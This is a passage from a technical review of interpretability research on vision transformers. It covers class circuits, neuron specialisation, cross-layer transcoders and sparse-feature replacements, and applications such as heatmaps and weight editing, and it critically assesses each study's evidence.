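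The ten neurons, 0.3% of the block, respond to class-like objects and strongly affect the class token for at least one image, but nobody measured how many images of the class the model would misclassify without them. Because the formula takes a maximum, one unusual photograph is enough to make a neuron critical. The formula also counts any change in the class token, including changes that move all class scores by the same amount and leave the prediction unchanged. For most of the examples, the researchers hadn't fine-tuned the model on the datasets that supplied the photographs, so it had no scores for those classes that an ablation could have changed.

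The same study found further evidence of specialised neurons by sorting neurons and images into matching groups, with as many groups as classes. It then measured how much of the squared activation fell within the matches. This "expertness" was higher in the late MLP layers of strongly pretrained models, though it often peaked before the last layer. Similar images therefore tend to activate the same group of neurons in these late layers, and a class may depend on the group rather than on a single neuron.

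### Learning a class circuit

To find out how much of a model is enough for one class, Zhang extracted class circuits from DeiT-III, a supervised model with the dimensions of ViT-B/16. A circuit can include any of 74,160 nodes. About half of these are the model's 36,864 MLP neurons. The rest are the coordinates of the attention and MLP layers' outputs and normalised inputs, plus the query, key and value of each attention head.

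Every node $i$ has a learned number $m_i$, and the circuit keeps the node if $m_i$ is positive. Mean ablation replaces all other nodes. The search minimises

$$\mathcal{L}(m) = \mathbb{E}_x\,\mathrm{CE}\big(z^m(x),\,y(x)\big) + \lambda \sum_i \sigma(m_i)$$

The first term is a classification loss on two scores, the logit of class $c$ and the highest logit among all other classes. The target $y(x)$ is 1 if the full model predicts $c$ for image $x$, and 0 otherwise. The second term uses the sigmoid function $\sigma$ to give a smooth count of the nodes kept, so a larger $\lambda$ gives a smaller circuit. Only half of the images show the class, so a circuit that always predicted "zebra" would fail here, though it would not have failed the neuron-path pruning test.

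The search targets the model's own decision because it could otherwise find rules that the model doesn't use. Zhang trained circuits on labels that assigned images of an unrelated class to the target class. The circuits did this with 92.9% accuracy on new images, using 19.0% of the nodes, so switching nodes on and off can give a trained model new behaviour.

Layer normalisation can also artificially strengthen the nodes that remain after ablation. If ablation reduces a token's standard deviation from 4 to 1, the normalisation divides by 1 instead of 4, so everything that remains becomes four times as strong, and a few nodes can have the effect of many. Zhang prevented this by dividing by the larger of the full model's standard deviation and the current one. Label-trained circuits had been able to use the amplification, and their accuracy fell by 22.6 percentage points when the normalisation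 was fixed at the full model's values. A circuit restricted in this way needs values from the full model, so it can't run by itself.

### Size and overlap of the circuits

Across 100 ImageNet classes, a circuit contained 15.0% of the nodes on average, or about 11,100. Zhang had trimmed the circuits to match the fidelity of those from other versions of the model. Their average fidelity was 0.69, where 0 is chance agreement with the full model and 1 is perfect agreement. When half the images are from the class, this means that the circuit and the full model make the same decision on roughly 85% of all the images.

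The circuits contained 7.3% of all attention-head nodes and MLP neurons combined. Even if they included every query, key and value node, they would still contain about 2,300 MLP neurons per class.

Both figures depend on the method:

| Change in the extraction | Average circuit size |
|---|---|
| None | 15.0% |
| Half the penalty $\lambda$ | 20.6% |
| Twice the penalty $\lambda$ | 7.5% |
| Resample instead of mean ablation | 19.8% |

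The last three rows cover 20 of the classes, and fidelity differs somewhat between rows. But trimming also leaves circuits larger than necessary. A circuit trained with the doubled penalty could match the fidelity of a trimmed circuit while using about 7 percentage points fewer nodes. The 15.0% is therefore better read as a sufficient size than as the minimum a decision needs.

Repeated searches for a class's circuit also don't always find the same neurons. Even two searches that processed the images in the same order found circuits of similar size with a Jaccard similarity (the number of shared nodes divided by the number that occur in either circuit) of only 0.65. This means that about 79% of each circuit's nodes also appeared in the other. A neuron that one run places in the zebra circuit may therefore be missing from it in the next.

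The circuits of different classes share a core set of nodes. Zhang found that 2.66% of all nodes, almost 2,000, appear in at least 90% of the class circuits, compared with 0.19% for random circuits of the same sizes. These nodes probably perform computations used for every class. Circuits of related classes overlap more than those of unrelated ones, but the average difference in Jaccard similarity is only 0.023.

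Decoding a class takes far fewer neurons than reproducing the model's decision. For each class and block, Zhang selected the neurons whose activation on the class token best separated the class from 99 others, and trained a probe on them. In a fine-tuned DeiT-III, a probe on eight neurons scored 0.884 in early blocks and 0.963 in late ones (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). Those eight are a tiny fraction of the neurons the circuits keep.

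### Restoring what pruning removed

A circuit that reproduces a decision might still be an artefact of the search. To test this, Zhang pruned the model without retraining it, removing the 70% of weights with the smallest product of weight size and typical input. Zhang then restored some of the lost weights inside one class's circuit, about 3.6% of the weights in the blocks, and measured how much of the class's lost log-probability this recovered.

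| Where the restored weights came from | Damage undone, summed over 100 classes |
|---|---|
| The class's own circuit | 93% |
| Other classes' circuits, random nodes, or similar weights outside the circuit | at most 42% |
| Best score for choosing weights by class, without a circuit | 65% |

Pruning reduced accuracy most for American alligators, from 92% to 48%, and restoring weights in the alligator circuit brought it back to 92%. A stricter comparison restored equal numbers of weights inside and outside the circuit, matched by layer and by importance for pruning. Restoring the weights inside the circuit recovered 94% of the lost accuracy, compared with 8% for those outside it.

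This is strong evidence, because the search for the circuits never involved a pruned model. The repairs also had to be specific to the class. Two other ways of choosing weights, based on gradients in the pruned model, didn't count as repairs because they made the model predict the class for almost every image. But the test restores about three million weights at a time, in both attention and MLP layers, so it supports the circuit as a whole and doesn't show which of its neurons are necessary.

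### One neuron, one class

If each class had its own neurons, they should be among the 50 last-block neurons that Zhang selected for each class by attribution patching. These neurons have an average discriminability of 0.853, which measures how well they separate the class from other images. At that score, a neuron that supports "zebra" is activated more by a random picture of a zebra than by a random other picture about 85% of the time.

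That is far from enough to identify a class. If the neuron's activations on both groups of pictures followed normal distributions with the same spread, a threshold that detected half of all zebras would also pick out about 7% of other pictures. In a collection with one zebra for every 999 other pictures, fewer than one in a hundred of the pictures picked out would show a zebra.

Many of the 50 neurons don't fire for their class. Discriminability counts a neuron that is unusually quiet on zebras the same way as one that is unusually active. Without this adjustment, the average score was 0.351, below the chance value of 0.5. If both kinds of neuron separate the classes equally well, about seven in ten of the selected neurons are quieter on the class than on other images. A large part of the evidence for a class therefore seems to be the low activity of neurons that would count against it. The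 images that activate such a neuron most would not reveal its connection to that class.

The second measure, label entropy, averaged 3.23 out of a possible 6.91, this time with natural logarithms. Taken at face value, it means that a neuron responds to about $e^{3.23} \approx 25$ classes. But half of the images in the calculation came from the class in question. A neuron that responded equally to every image would give that class a share of one half and divide the rest among 999 others:

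$$H = \tfrac12 \ln 2 + \tfrac12 \ln(2 \cdot 999) \approx 4.1$$

A neuron that responded equally to all other classes would reach the observed 3.23 if it responded only about 1.7 times as strongly to its own class. The observed value is therefore much closer to no selectivity than it appears when compared with the maximum of 6.91.

The entropy also describes activations that can't affect the prediction. Zhang measured discriminability on the class token but entropy on the patch tokens, using the strongest response on any patch. The last MLP layer's output on the patch tokens never reaches the class head. The entropy shows that these neurons respond broadly to image patches, but not how many classes they distinguish on the class token. The main evidence against "one neuron, one class" is therefore the discriminability and the size of the circuits.

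### Fine-tuning changes the neurons

These scores are not fixed properties of a model that recognises the same 1,000 classes. Zhang trained DeiT-III for two more epochs on ImageNet, with and without pruning it first:

| Version of DeiT-III | Accuracy | Discriminability | Label entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 83.7% | 0.853 | 3.23 |
| Fine-tuned at a very low learning rate | 83.0% | 0.798 | 3.29 |
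| Fine-tuned | 81.6% | 0.773 | 3.40 |
| 70% of weights pruned, then fine-tuned | 80.4% | 0.791 | 3.39 |
| 90% of weights pruned, then fine-tuned | 61.5% | 0.774 | 3.80 |

Ordinary fine-tuning lowered discriminability more than anything else in the table, including removing 90% of the weights. The 90%-pruned model is 20 points less accurate than the unpruned fine-tuned one, but its neurons separate the classes equally well. As Leavitt and Morcos found for convolutional networks, networks with more selective neurons don't reliably classify better.

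Fine-tuning also lowered discriminability in DeiT-B. Compared with fine-tuning alone, pruning 70% of the weights raised discriminability in DeiT-III but lowered it in DeiT-B. Circuit size hardly changed in either model. In DeiT-III it rose from 15.0% to 15.8% of the nodes, so pruning didn't concentrate a decision in fewer neurons.

Each version has its own 50 most important neurons per class, so the drop could mean that the same neurons became less selective or that less selective neurons became more important. Either way, a description of the neurons most important to a class may no longer be accurate after a short round of fine-tuning on familiar data.

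### Circuits made of connections

A circuit can also consist of connections instead of neurons. *Seeing Through Circuits* (Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues, 2026) represents a model as a graph in which each attention head and each whole MLP layer is one node. Each edge represents one node's contribution to another node's input. A base-size model has about 2,000 edges.

To test an edge, the researchers use pairs of images. One shows the object, and in the other an image editor has replaced the object with plausible background. They replace the value passed along the edge with the value from the edited image. If the class logit changes by less than a set threshold, they leave the edge out and go on to the next. Each search uses 128 images that the model classifies correctly.

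For a supervised ViT-B, circuits with fewer than 10% of the edges gave almost perfect accuracy on the class. The best gradient-based method needed about ten times as many edges for similar accuracy. Circuits for related classes again overlapped more. The circuits for two corgi breeds shared many edges, and in OpenCLIP the revolver circuit was most similar to those for rifles.

The accuracy figure is less impressive than it sounds because it covers only images of the circuit's own class. A circuit that answered with that class for every image would score 100%. Żukowska and colleagues provide some evidence against this, since merged circuits for two classes could tell the two apart without further training. The edges outside the circuit also keep working, using activations from the edited image, so they still carry whatever the background reveals about the class. Only the evidence from the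 object has to pass through the 10% of edges in the circuit.

Repeated searches for the same class, each using a new sample of images, found circuits with a Jaccard similarity of 0.6 to 0.8. A stable core of 34.5% of the edges appeared in at least 90% of the runs. Żukowska and colleagues attribute the variation to redundancy, with several overlapping sets of edges able to perform the same function. But some of the variation must be sampling noise, because the circuits became more similar as the number of images grew from 8 to 128.

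Edges that start from attention heads were the least stable in both CLIP and the supervised model, so the contributions of MLP layers seem to be the more dependable part of a circuit. This may be because the graph gives each block 12 attention heads, which can substitute for one another, but only one MLP node. That node contains 3,072 neurons, and an edge that leaves it carries the sum of their outputs. The method can therefore show that a class depends on the MLP layer of block 11, for example, but not how many of that layer's neurons it depends on.

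## Replacing MLP layers with sparse learned features

Class circuits built from a model's own units contain thousands of nodes, and many of their neurons are polysemantic, so even a correct circuit can be hard to read. One remedy is to train another network to represent the same activations with a larger set of units, called features, only a few of which are active at a time. Two things that share a neuron, such as wheels and clock faces, can then have separate features.

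### Autoencoders, transcoders and cross-layer transcoders

A sparse autoencoder takes a vector $x$ from inside the model and tries to reproduce that same vector:

$$z = \mathrm{TopK}\big((x-b)W_{\text{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat{x} = b + \sum_j z_j d_j$$

TopK keeps the $k$ largest numbers and sets the rest to zero. Feature $j$ has output vector $d_j$, and $b$ is a learned constant. Training minimises $\|x-\hat{x}\|^2$. The limit on active features forces the autoencoder to find directions that describe typical vectors in few terms. The features describe what a vector contains, but not how the model computed it.

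A transcoder reads the input of an MLP layer and tries to reproduce the layer's output:

$$z = \mathrm{TopK}(xW_{\text{enc}} + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \mathrm{TC}(x) = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_j z_j d_j$$

Training minimises $\|\mathrm{MLP}(x)-\mathrm{TC}(x)\|^2$, where TC is the transcoder. The transcoder has the same form as the MLP layer, so each feature has a key vector and a value vector, just as a neuron does. But a transcoder usually has many more units and strictly limits how many can be active. Researchers can also run the model with transcoders in place of its MLP layers, and the result is called a replacement model.

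In a cross-layer transcoder, the features of one block also help to reproduce the MLP outputs of later blocks:

$$\hat{y}_m = \sum_{\ell \le m} z_\ell D_{\ell m}$$

The vector $z_\ell$ holds the feature activations in block $\ell$, the output matrix $D_{\ell m}$ turns them into a contribution to block $m$, and $\hat{y}_m$ is the reconstructed MLP output there. Training minimises the error in all blocks together. A pattern that affects several later layers needs only one feature, while separate transcoders would detect it again in every block. The drawback is the large number of weights, since a 12-block model needs 78 output matrices.

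### How closely the substitutes match

Chatzoudis, Polyzos and colleagues (2026), in *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?*, trained cross-layer transcoders for two CLIP models, ViT-B/32 and ViT-B/16, using separate transcoders for CIFAR-100, COCO (photographs of everyday scenes) and ImageNet-100 (100 ImageNet classes). Each block had 12,288 features, and in most versions 128 of them could be active on a token. By the formula above, a transcoder of this size has about 850 million weights, compared with 57 million in the MLP layers it imitates.

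The researchers measured the match by the share of variance explained,

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum\|y-\hat{y}\|^2}{\sum\|y-\bar{y}\|^2}$$

which is 1 for a perfect copy and 0 for a substitute that always returns the average output $\bar{y}$. Averaged over blocks, it was between 0.89 and 0.95 in 17 of 18 settings and 0.85 in the other. ViT-B/16 was easier to imitate than ViT-B/32 in every setting. Chatzoudis and colleagues suspect that smaller patches hold simpler content.

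The match was almost perfect in the first and last blocks of ViT-B/32, at 0.96 or more, but fell to about 0.86 around blocks 8 to 10. Gandelsman and colleagues found the largest second-order effects in blocks 9 to 11 of the same type of model, so the substitute is least accurate near the blocks where the neurons seem to contribute most to the class.

Ding and colleagues used a separate transcoder for each layer, with 49,152 features of which 1,024 were active on each token. The transcoders explained 92.2% of the variance in CLIP and 98.0% in DINOv2. But the MLP output has only 768 numbers, so 1,024 active features are more than enough to build any output vector. The number of active features is also a third of the number of neurons in the layer. Most of the active features are weak, however, and the circuits Ding and colleagues traced for single images contained an average of 162 features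 across all 12 layers.

A sparse replacement matches the MLP layer more closely when it has more features and more of them are active at once, but the features can become harder to interpret. Chen, Li and Peng (2026), in *"World Knowledge" in the Weights*, varied both numbers for a cross-layer transcoder of CLIP. With larger values, the transcoder explained more variance but scored lower on how coherent each feature's images were. They chose 6,144 features per layer, with about 35 active.

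A high $R^2$ can also come from very few features. Zhang trained autoencoders with 24,576 features on the class token of DeiT-III. After the fourth block, about 16 active features explained 99.98% of the variance, and only 0.07% of the features, or about 17, were ever used. The class token at that depth must vary almost entirely along a few directions. An autoencoder that captures those directions gets a high $R^2$, even if it misses a direction with less variance that matters more for the class.

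### Classification with replaced layers

To test the substitutes in use, Chatzoudis and colleagues replaced the MLP layers of CLIP and measured zero-shot accuracy. Each replaced layer received the output of the replaced layers before it, so errors could build up. The table shows percentages for ViT-B/32 with 128 active features:

| Dataset | Unchanged model | Class token only, all 12 blocks | All tokens, blocks 8–12 | All tokens, blocks 4–12 | All tokens, all 12 blocks |
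|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 61.65 | 61.74 | 62.08 | 54.84 | 51.12 |
| COCO | 43.12 | 43.36 | 43.10 | 41.34 | 39.12 |
| ImageNet-100 | 80.42 | 80.86 | 80.44 | 75.36 | 68.90 |

The late blocks were easy to replace, but replacing all the blocks for all the tokens lowered accuracy by 4 to 12 percentage points. This may be partly because the transcoders were trained only on activations from the original model, so they never learned to handle inputs distorted by earlier replacements. Separate transcoders for each layer performed similarly, and slightly better when they replaced all the blocks for all the tokens (70.10% on ImageNet-100). The advantage of the cross-layer version is that it shows which earlier blocks contribute.

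The class-token result is less impressive than it looks, and the patch-token results are a better test of the transcoders. Gandelsman and colleagues had already found that CLIP loses only one to three points of accuracy when the direct effects of all its MLP layers are held constant. Replacing each MLP output on the class token with its average might therefore work almost as well as using a transcoder, but Chatzoudis and colleagues don't report that baseline.

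Unchanged accuracy can also hide changed decisions. For ViT-B/32 on CIFAR-100, Chatzoudis and colleagues counted how often the predicted class differed from the original model's:

| Replaced outputs | Change in accuracy (points) | Predictions that changed |
|---|---|---|
| Class token, all 12 blocks | +0.07 | 10.4% |
| Patch tokens, blocks 11–12 | −0.13 | 2.5% |
| Patch tokens, blocks 8–12 | +0.05 | 15.0% |
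| Patch tokens, all 12 blocks | −11.1 | 35.2% |

In the third row, the replacement model is as accurate as the original but gives a different answer for about one image in seven. About as many answers must have changed from wrong to right as from right to wrong, and others changed from one wrong class to another. Anyone using the replacement model to explain a particular prediction should first check that both models make it.

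For the same reason, higher accuracy isn't evidence that a substitute is better. One version, which also allowed negative feature activations, raised accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 61.65% to 63.18% when it replaced the patch outputs of blocks 8 to 12. This version was trained on CIFAR-100 images, so it may have adapted CLIP to that dataset by leaving out variation that is rare or unhelpful in it.

Ding and colleagues had better results. They replaced all 12 MLP layers of a CLIP ViT-B/32 with transcoders, and accuracy on their icons for abstract concepts fell only from 74.3% to 72.9%. The original and modified models gave the same prediction for 90.2% of images. The transcoders were trained on ImageNet photographs, so they carried over to quite different pictures. They also had eight times as many active features as those of Chatzoudis and colleagues, which probably explains much of the difference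 in results, though the task and the CLIP version also differed.

Neither study replaced the MLP layers of a supervised classifier, where late MLP layers seem to write class information more directly than in CLIP.

### Which blocks receive the credit

A cross-layer transcoder splits each reconstructed MLP output into one contribution per source block, $c_{\ell m} = z_\ell D_{\ell m}$. Chatzoudis and colleagues score each contribution by how far it points along the total:

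$$C_{\ell m} = \frac{c_{\ell m}\cdot\hat{y}_m}{\|\hat{y}_m\|^2}$$

They average this over tokens and images. If two blocks contribute $(1.5, 1)$ and $(0.5, -1)$, the total is $(2, 0)$ and the scores are 0.75 and 0.25. The scores for one target add to 1, and a block whose contribution points against the total has a negative score.

On patch tokens, a block's features accounted for most of its MLP output, with small contributions from neighbouring blocks. Block 1 also contributed noticeably throughout, perhaps because edges and textures remain useful. On the class token, many blocks contributed, and several early ones contributed as much as the target block or more. Chatzoudis and colleagues conclude that the final class token gathers information from the whole depth of the network.

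This conclusion goes further than the measurement, because the scores divide up only the MLP output of block 12, one of the 25 vectors that make up the final class token. The published formula also has no constant term, so features have to supply the part of the output that is the same for every image. Early class-token features are well suited to this because the class token barely differs between images at that stage. Some of the credit that early blocks receive may therefore reflect this constant rather than information about the image. Subtracting from each contribution its average across images before scoring would remove the constant.

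The researchers tested the scores by removing contributions to the MLP output of block 12. On ImageNet-100, accuracy fell from 80.54% to 74.94% without the highest-scoring contribution, and was 80.56% with only the top four. On CIFAR-100, accuracy fell from 61.31% to 59.68% without the highest-scoring contribution, and almost as much, to 59.96%, with only the top four. Removed contributions were set to zero, so the drop on ImageNet-100 could again come partly from losing a constant. Mean ablation would separate that effect from the loss of information that varies between images, and removing a low-scoring contribution would show how much accuracy falls when any contribution is removed.

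### Circuits made of features

*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* uses autoencoders to replace the residual stream between blocks instead of the MLP layers. The nodes of its circuits are features, and gradients estimate how strongly a feature in one layer affects one in the next. In a supervised ViT-B/16, the first six layers of the circuit for a Granny Smith apple contained mainly features for green. Features for round shapes appeared in the seventh layer, features for round fruit in the ninth, and a feature specific to Granny Smiths in the tenth. The gradients cover attention and MLP layers together, so the circuit doesn't show which of them combined "green" and "round".

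The researchers measured how much of the class score a circuit $C$ preserves:

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(C)-m(\varnothing)}{m(G)-m(\varnothing)}$$

Here $m$ is the logit of the class minus the average logit, $G$ is the full graph, and $\varnothing$ is the graph with every unit set to its median. They averaged the result over circuits of different sizes, on 1,500 ImageNet images:

| Units in the circuit | Supervised ViT | DINOv2 | CLIP |
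|---|---|---|---|
| Original units, ordinary gradients | 26.3% | 26.7% | 30.2% |
| Original units, corrected gradients | 61.4% | 42.8% | 32.4% |
| Features, ordinary gradients | 74.2% | 64.1% | 52.2% |
| Features, corrected gradients | 94.1% | 85.1% | 82.3% |
| Random features | 30.2% | 27.5% | 27.0% |

The paper calls the original units neurons, but they appear to be the coordinates of the residual stream. No nonlinearity acts on these coordinates separately, so there is little reason to expect each one to have its own meaning. MLP neurons might do much better, since Arora and colleagues needed only about 200 of them to reproduce a grammatical choice in language models. The correction for noisy gradients also more than doubled the original units' score in the supervised ViT, so some of their apparent weakness came from the selection method.

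In this study, the features leave up to 15% of the variance unexplained. The graph accounts for this remainder with an error node in each layer, but an important error node means that part of the explanation is missing. The paper's circuit for a feature that detects the left side of objects contains one such node.

Chen and colleagues read connections directly from the weights of a cross-layer transcoder. If feature $s$ writes the vectors $d_{s,l}$ to the layers $l$ between it and a later feature $t$, and $t$ has the key vector $k_t$, the weight of the connection is

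$$w_{s\to t} = \Big(\sum_l d_{s,l}\Big)\cdot k_t$$

Computing this product requires no images, and the same product can be computed from the value vector of one ordinary neuron and the key vector of a later one. But two features can have a large weight and almost never be active together, so Chen and colleagues multiply each weight by how often both features are active at once. A weight of 0.6 between features that are active together 1% of the time becomes 0.006, while a weight of 0.2 between features that are active together 10% of the time becomes 0.02 and now ranks higher. The result therefore depends on the images, although Chen and colleagues describe the circuits as independent of the input.

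To test the connections, they chose 50 ImageNet classes and applied mean ablation to the ten features with the strongest connections in each class's circuit:

| Model | No ablation | Random features | Weights times coincidence | Weights only | Coincidence only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 60% | 66% | 22% | 48% | 50% |
| DINO | 76% | 73% | 62% | 67% | 72% |
| Supervised ViT | 70% | 66% | 44% | 60% | 62% |

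Random features are again a weak control, and it is unclear why removing them raised CLIP's accuracy. The features in the last column are a better control because they are often active with the class. Removing them did much less harm than removing the features chosen by both criteria, so the weights add information about which features the model uses.

The weights leave out attention, so they can't represent how a feature on one patch supports a feature on another. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their transcoders reflect attention only indirectly.

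Chen and colleagues also compared the overall pattern of connections. CLIP had many strong connections between deep layers, DINO between shallow and middle layers, and the supervised ViT mostly between neighbouring layers. The supervised model had a feature for cats by about block 9. They relate these patterns to the strengths of each kind of training, such as CLIP's ability to generalise, but this link is tentative because they compared only one model of each kind.

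### Whether features are more class-specific than neurons

People find features easier to interpret than the original units. In the blind ratings for the residual replacement model, the researchers and 16 non-experts judged whether a unit's images shared a recognisable pattern, and features scored higher in every layer. Features scored lowest in the middle layers, where some responded to things like the gap between two objects. As with the circuits, though, the comparison is limited because the original units were probably not MLP neurons.

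A feature can be easy to interpret without being specific to one class. In the one direct comparison with MLP neurons, the neurons scored higher on Zhang's measure of discriminability in DeiT-III, averaging 0.853 against 0.687 for autoencoder features, where 0.5 is chance. A second autoencoder also averaged 0.687, so the lower score doesn't depend on one unlucky training run.

The two sets of units aren't comparable, however. Zhang chose the neurons by their estimated effect on the class logit, but chose the features by their average activation on images of the class. Choosing by activation favours features that are active on almost every image, as it favoured neurons in BERT that were active on almost every input. The neurons also came from inside the last MLP layer, while the features described the class token after that layer, which includes everything that earlier layers added.

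Discriminability can also underrate sparse features. Suppose a feature fires on 40% of zebra pictures and on no others. If we compare a random zebra picture with a random other picture, the feature fires on neither 60% of the time, and such ties count as half. Its score is therefore $0.4 + 0.5 \times 0.6 = 0.7$. Yet several such features, each covering a different view of the animal, could together identify zebras perfectly.

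The training data matters too. Zhang trained the autoencoder only on class tokens, and 85.9% of its features were never active, leaving about 3,500 active features, hardly more than the layer's 3,072 neurons. Training on all tokens reduced the unused share to 37% but lowered the explained variance from 99% to 95%. The comparison between features and neurons would be fairer if both were selected by the same estimate of their effect on the class logit.

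Labels can make features look more specific than they are. Ding and colleagues label a feature with the concepts whose presence correlates with its activation, but only allow concepts that occur in the current image. They note that a feature that responds to both red and circles is therefore labelled "red" when the image contains no circle. The label may be right for that image, but labels chosen this way can't show that the features in a circuit are monosemantic.

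### Same output, different computation

Training rewards a transcoder for matching the MLP layers' outputs, even if it computes them differently. For example, a model might detect stripes in block 3 and a horse-like shape in block 6, then combine them into "zebra" in block 9. A cross-layer transcoder could let the stripe feature in block 3 write most of the "zebra" output directly. The transcoder and the model would nearly always agree on ordinary photographs, because most animals with such stripes are zebras. They might disagree on a striped sofa, and the transcoder's circuit would omit the horse-like shape that the model uses.

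Cross-layer transcoders are especially open to such shortcuts because they allow connections that skip the blocks in between. Per-layer transcoders can't skip blocks, but they can still rely on correlations within their own inputs. Images that break the usual correlations would be a stronger test than more images of the same kind.

To test the connections in the residual replacement model more directly, the researchers ablated a circuit's features in one layer and measured how much the activations of its features in later layers fell. The drop was about 54% in all three models, compared with 31% to 36% for random circuits. The selected connections therefore have a real effect, but random circuits produce a drop more than half as large.

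Ding and colleagues found that adding noise to the features on the strongest paths lowered the probability of the correct concept about sevenfold, while the same noise on random features had almost no effect. But to restore the concept's logit almost fully, they had to supplement their circuits with the most active 3% to 4% of the features outside them.

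## Using neuron findings to explain and correct image classifiers

Someone who uses a classifier may want to explain a prediction, find out when the model fails, or correct a failure without retraining the whole model. Findings about neurons can help with these tasks, but so can methods that don't use neurons, such as maps of the model's attention or small changes to the class head. The findings are useful in practice only if they work better than these alternatives.

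### Heatmaps for each block

Vilas and colleagues use class-head projection to make heatmaps of the patches that would help the model recognise a class. For one image, a class $c$ and an attention head $h$ in block $b$, the method works as follows:

1. Multiply the class token after block $b$ by the class head and apply softmax, which gives each class $k$ a probability $q_k$.
2. Compute the loss $\ell = -\log q_c$. It is small if the class token already favours class $c$.
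3. For each patch $j$, compute $-\partial \ell/\partial A_j$, where $A_j$ is the attention that the class token pays to the patch. This is the rate at which the loss would fall if the patch received more attention.
4. Colour each patch by this number. Adding up the numbers from all heads and blocks gives one map for the whole model.

If we leave out normalisation and the MLP layer at the end of the block, step 3 gives

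$$-\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial A_j} = \Big(w_c - \sum_k q_k w_k\Big)\cdot\big(x_j W^h\big)$$

where $x_j$ is the patch token and $W^h$ is the head's fixed matrix. A patch scores high if the vector that the head copies from it points towards class $c$ more than towards the classes the token currently favours. Since $W^h$ is part of the formula, the method allows for the way this head transforms the patch, which a direct projection of patch tokens does not.

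The map can be computed for any class, so for an image of an impala that ViT-B/32 misclassified as an ibex, one can compare the patches that support each class. A bright patch can still have contributed almost nothing, because its gradient may be large while its attention is close to zero. Vilas and colleagues suggest comparing the map with the actual attention weights to see what the model fails to use.

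To test the combined map, they removed patches from ViT-B/32 in order of importance, measured accuracy after each step, and computed the area under the resulting curve. They compared the map with an established method by Chefer and colleagues:

| Patches removed first | Better result | Vilas and colleagues | Chefer and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least important | higher | 83.63% | 84.54% |
| Most important | lower | 41.28% | 39.29% |

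Both methods clearly beat a random order, and the older one is slightly ahead on both tests. The newer method's advantage would be its separate maps for each block and head, but the removal test covers only their sum. The newer method also relies on attention gradients and the class head and doesn't single out any neurons, so its results are not evidence that knowing about neurons helps to explain a prediction.

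### Outlining objects with neurons

Gandelsman and colleagues use individual CLIP neurons to locate objects in images. They summarise each neuron's second-order effects as a direction $r_i$ and compare it with the encoded class name $t_c$. The 200 neurons with the largest $|r_i \cdot t_c|$, out of 9,216 in three late layers, are treated as relevant to the class. The researchers average these neurons' activations on each patch, rescale the averages from 0 to 1, and mark every patch above 0.5 as part of the object.

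They tested the outlines on ImageNet pictures with hand-drawn object masks. Overlap in the table is the area shared by the predicted and true regions divided by the area they cover together, averaged over object and background:

| Method | What it uses | Pixels correct | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gandelsman and colleagues | 200 neurons | 78.1% | 59.0% |
| TextSpan | direct effects on the output | 76.5% | 58.1% |
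| Raw attention | attention weights | 69.6% | 49.8% |
| Chefer and colleagues | attention and gradients | 68.9% | 49.1% |
| Grad-CAM | gradients | 67.3% | 39.3% |

The neuron method scores higher than every other method, but it leads TextSpan by only 1.6 points on the pixel measure and 0.9 on the overlap measure. TextSpan comes from the same group's earlier work on attention heads. The neuron maps tend to cover more of the object, while TextSpan highlights the object's most distinctive parts.

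A method can also outline an object well without explaining the classification well. The selection ignores the sign of $r_i \cdot t_c$, so a neuron that lowers the "zebra" score can contribute as much to the zebra outline as one that raises it. When a picture has one main object, neurons that respond to objects in general would also produce a good outline. Repeating the test with the 200 neurons chosen for a different class would show how much the result depends on the class.

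### Predicting confusions from shared neurons

If one CLIP neuron responds to two unrelated things, the presence of one may count as evidence for the other. Gandelsman and colleagues used this to predict which added objects would mislead the model. For a pair of classes, they selected the 100 neurons most important for telling them apart and looked for other concepts in the neurons' text descriptions. They used an image generator to draw the correct class with some of these concepts, and removed by hand any picture that showed the wrong class or lacked the right one.

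The table shows how many of 100 pictures CLIP assigned to the wrong class, averaged over three repetitions:

| Correct class → wrong class | Shared neurons | Random neurons | Neurons described by indirect effects | Words similar to the class difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horse → automobile | 5.3 | 1.0 | 2.8 | 1.0 |
| Dog → deer | 22.7 | 0.3 | 6.3 | 3.3 |
| Bird → frog | 8.0 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 5.0 |
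| Ship → truck | 5.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Ship → automobile | 7.0 | 1.3 | 0.0 | 1.3 |

The last column is the most important comparison because its method ignores neurons and picks words directly by their position in CLIP's text space. Averaged over the five pairs, words chosen through shared neurons misled the model in about 10% of pictures, compared with about 2% for words chosen by similarity. Shared neurons have a clear advantage overall, although the difference for birds and frogs is within the variation between repetitions. This is probably the best evidence that descriptions of individual neurons reveal something about a classifier that a simpler method misses.

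The predictions are still wrong far more often than right, so they are most useful as a list of combinations to test. The experiment also doesn't show that the shared neurons caused the errors. Showing that would require ablating the neurons and checking whether CLIP then classified the misleading pictures correctly.

### Editing MLP weights

Yang, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Where to Edit Vision Transformers*, made one of the first attempts to correct single errors by changing MLP weights. They began with 100 pictures of volleyball that ViT-B/16 misclassified as basketball, and fine-tuned three neighbouring layers at a time. Editing the MLP layers of blocks 8 to 10 gave the best balance between correcting similar errors and preserving other predictions. Editing attention layers disturbed unrelated predictions more.

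Within those three blocks, a second network chooses which neurons' key and value vectors to change for a given picture. The researchers trained it on ordinary photographs with a patch from another picture pasted in. It learned to choose weights that could be fine-tuned in a few steps to restore the prediction for the original photograph. To correct a real error, the researchers fine-tune only the chosen weights until the model gives the right answer. The smallest edits in the study changed 5% of the vectors in the three layers, or 0.83% of the model's parameters.

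The test set contained 2,354 natural photographs, 860 generated oil paintings and 1,092 generated scenes with stage lighting. Almost every editing method, including plain fine-tuning, corrected nearly 100% of the single errors, so this figure is little help in judging the choice of neurons. The methods differed in what else they changed. Yang and colleagues measured how often an edit also corrected errors of the same kind, and how well it preserved predictions for 2,071 pictures that the model had been nearly undecided about. No method did very well on both, but theirs had the best trade-off. It also beat a method that selects weights by integrated gradients, so the neurons with the highest attribution scores weren't the best to edit.

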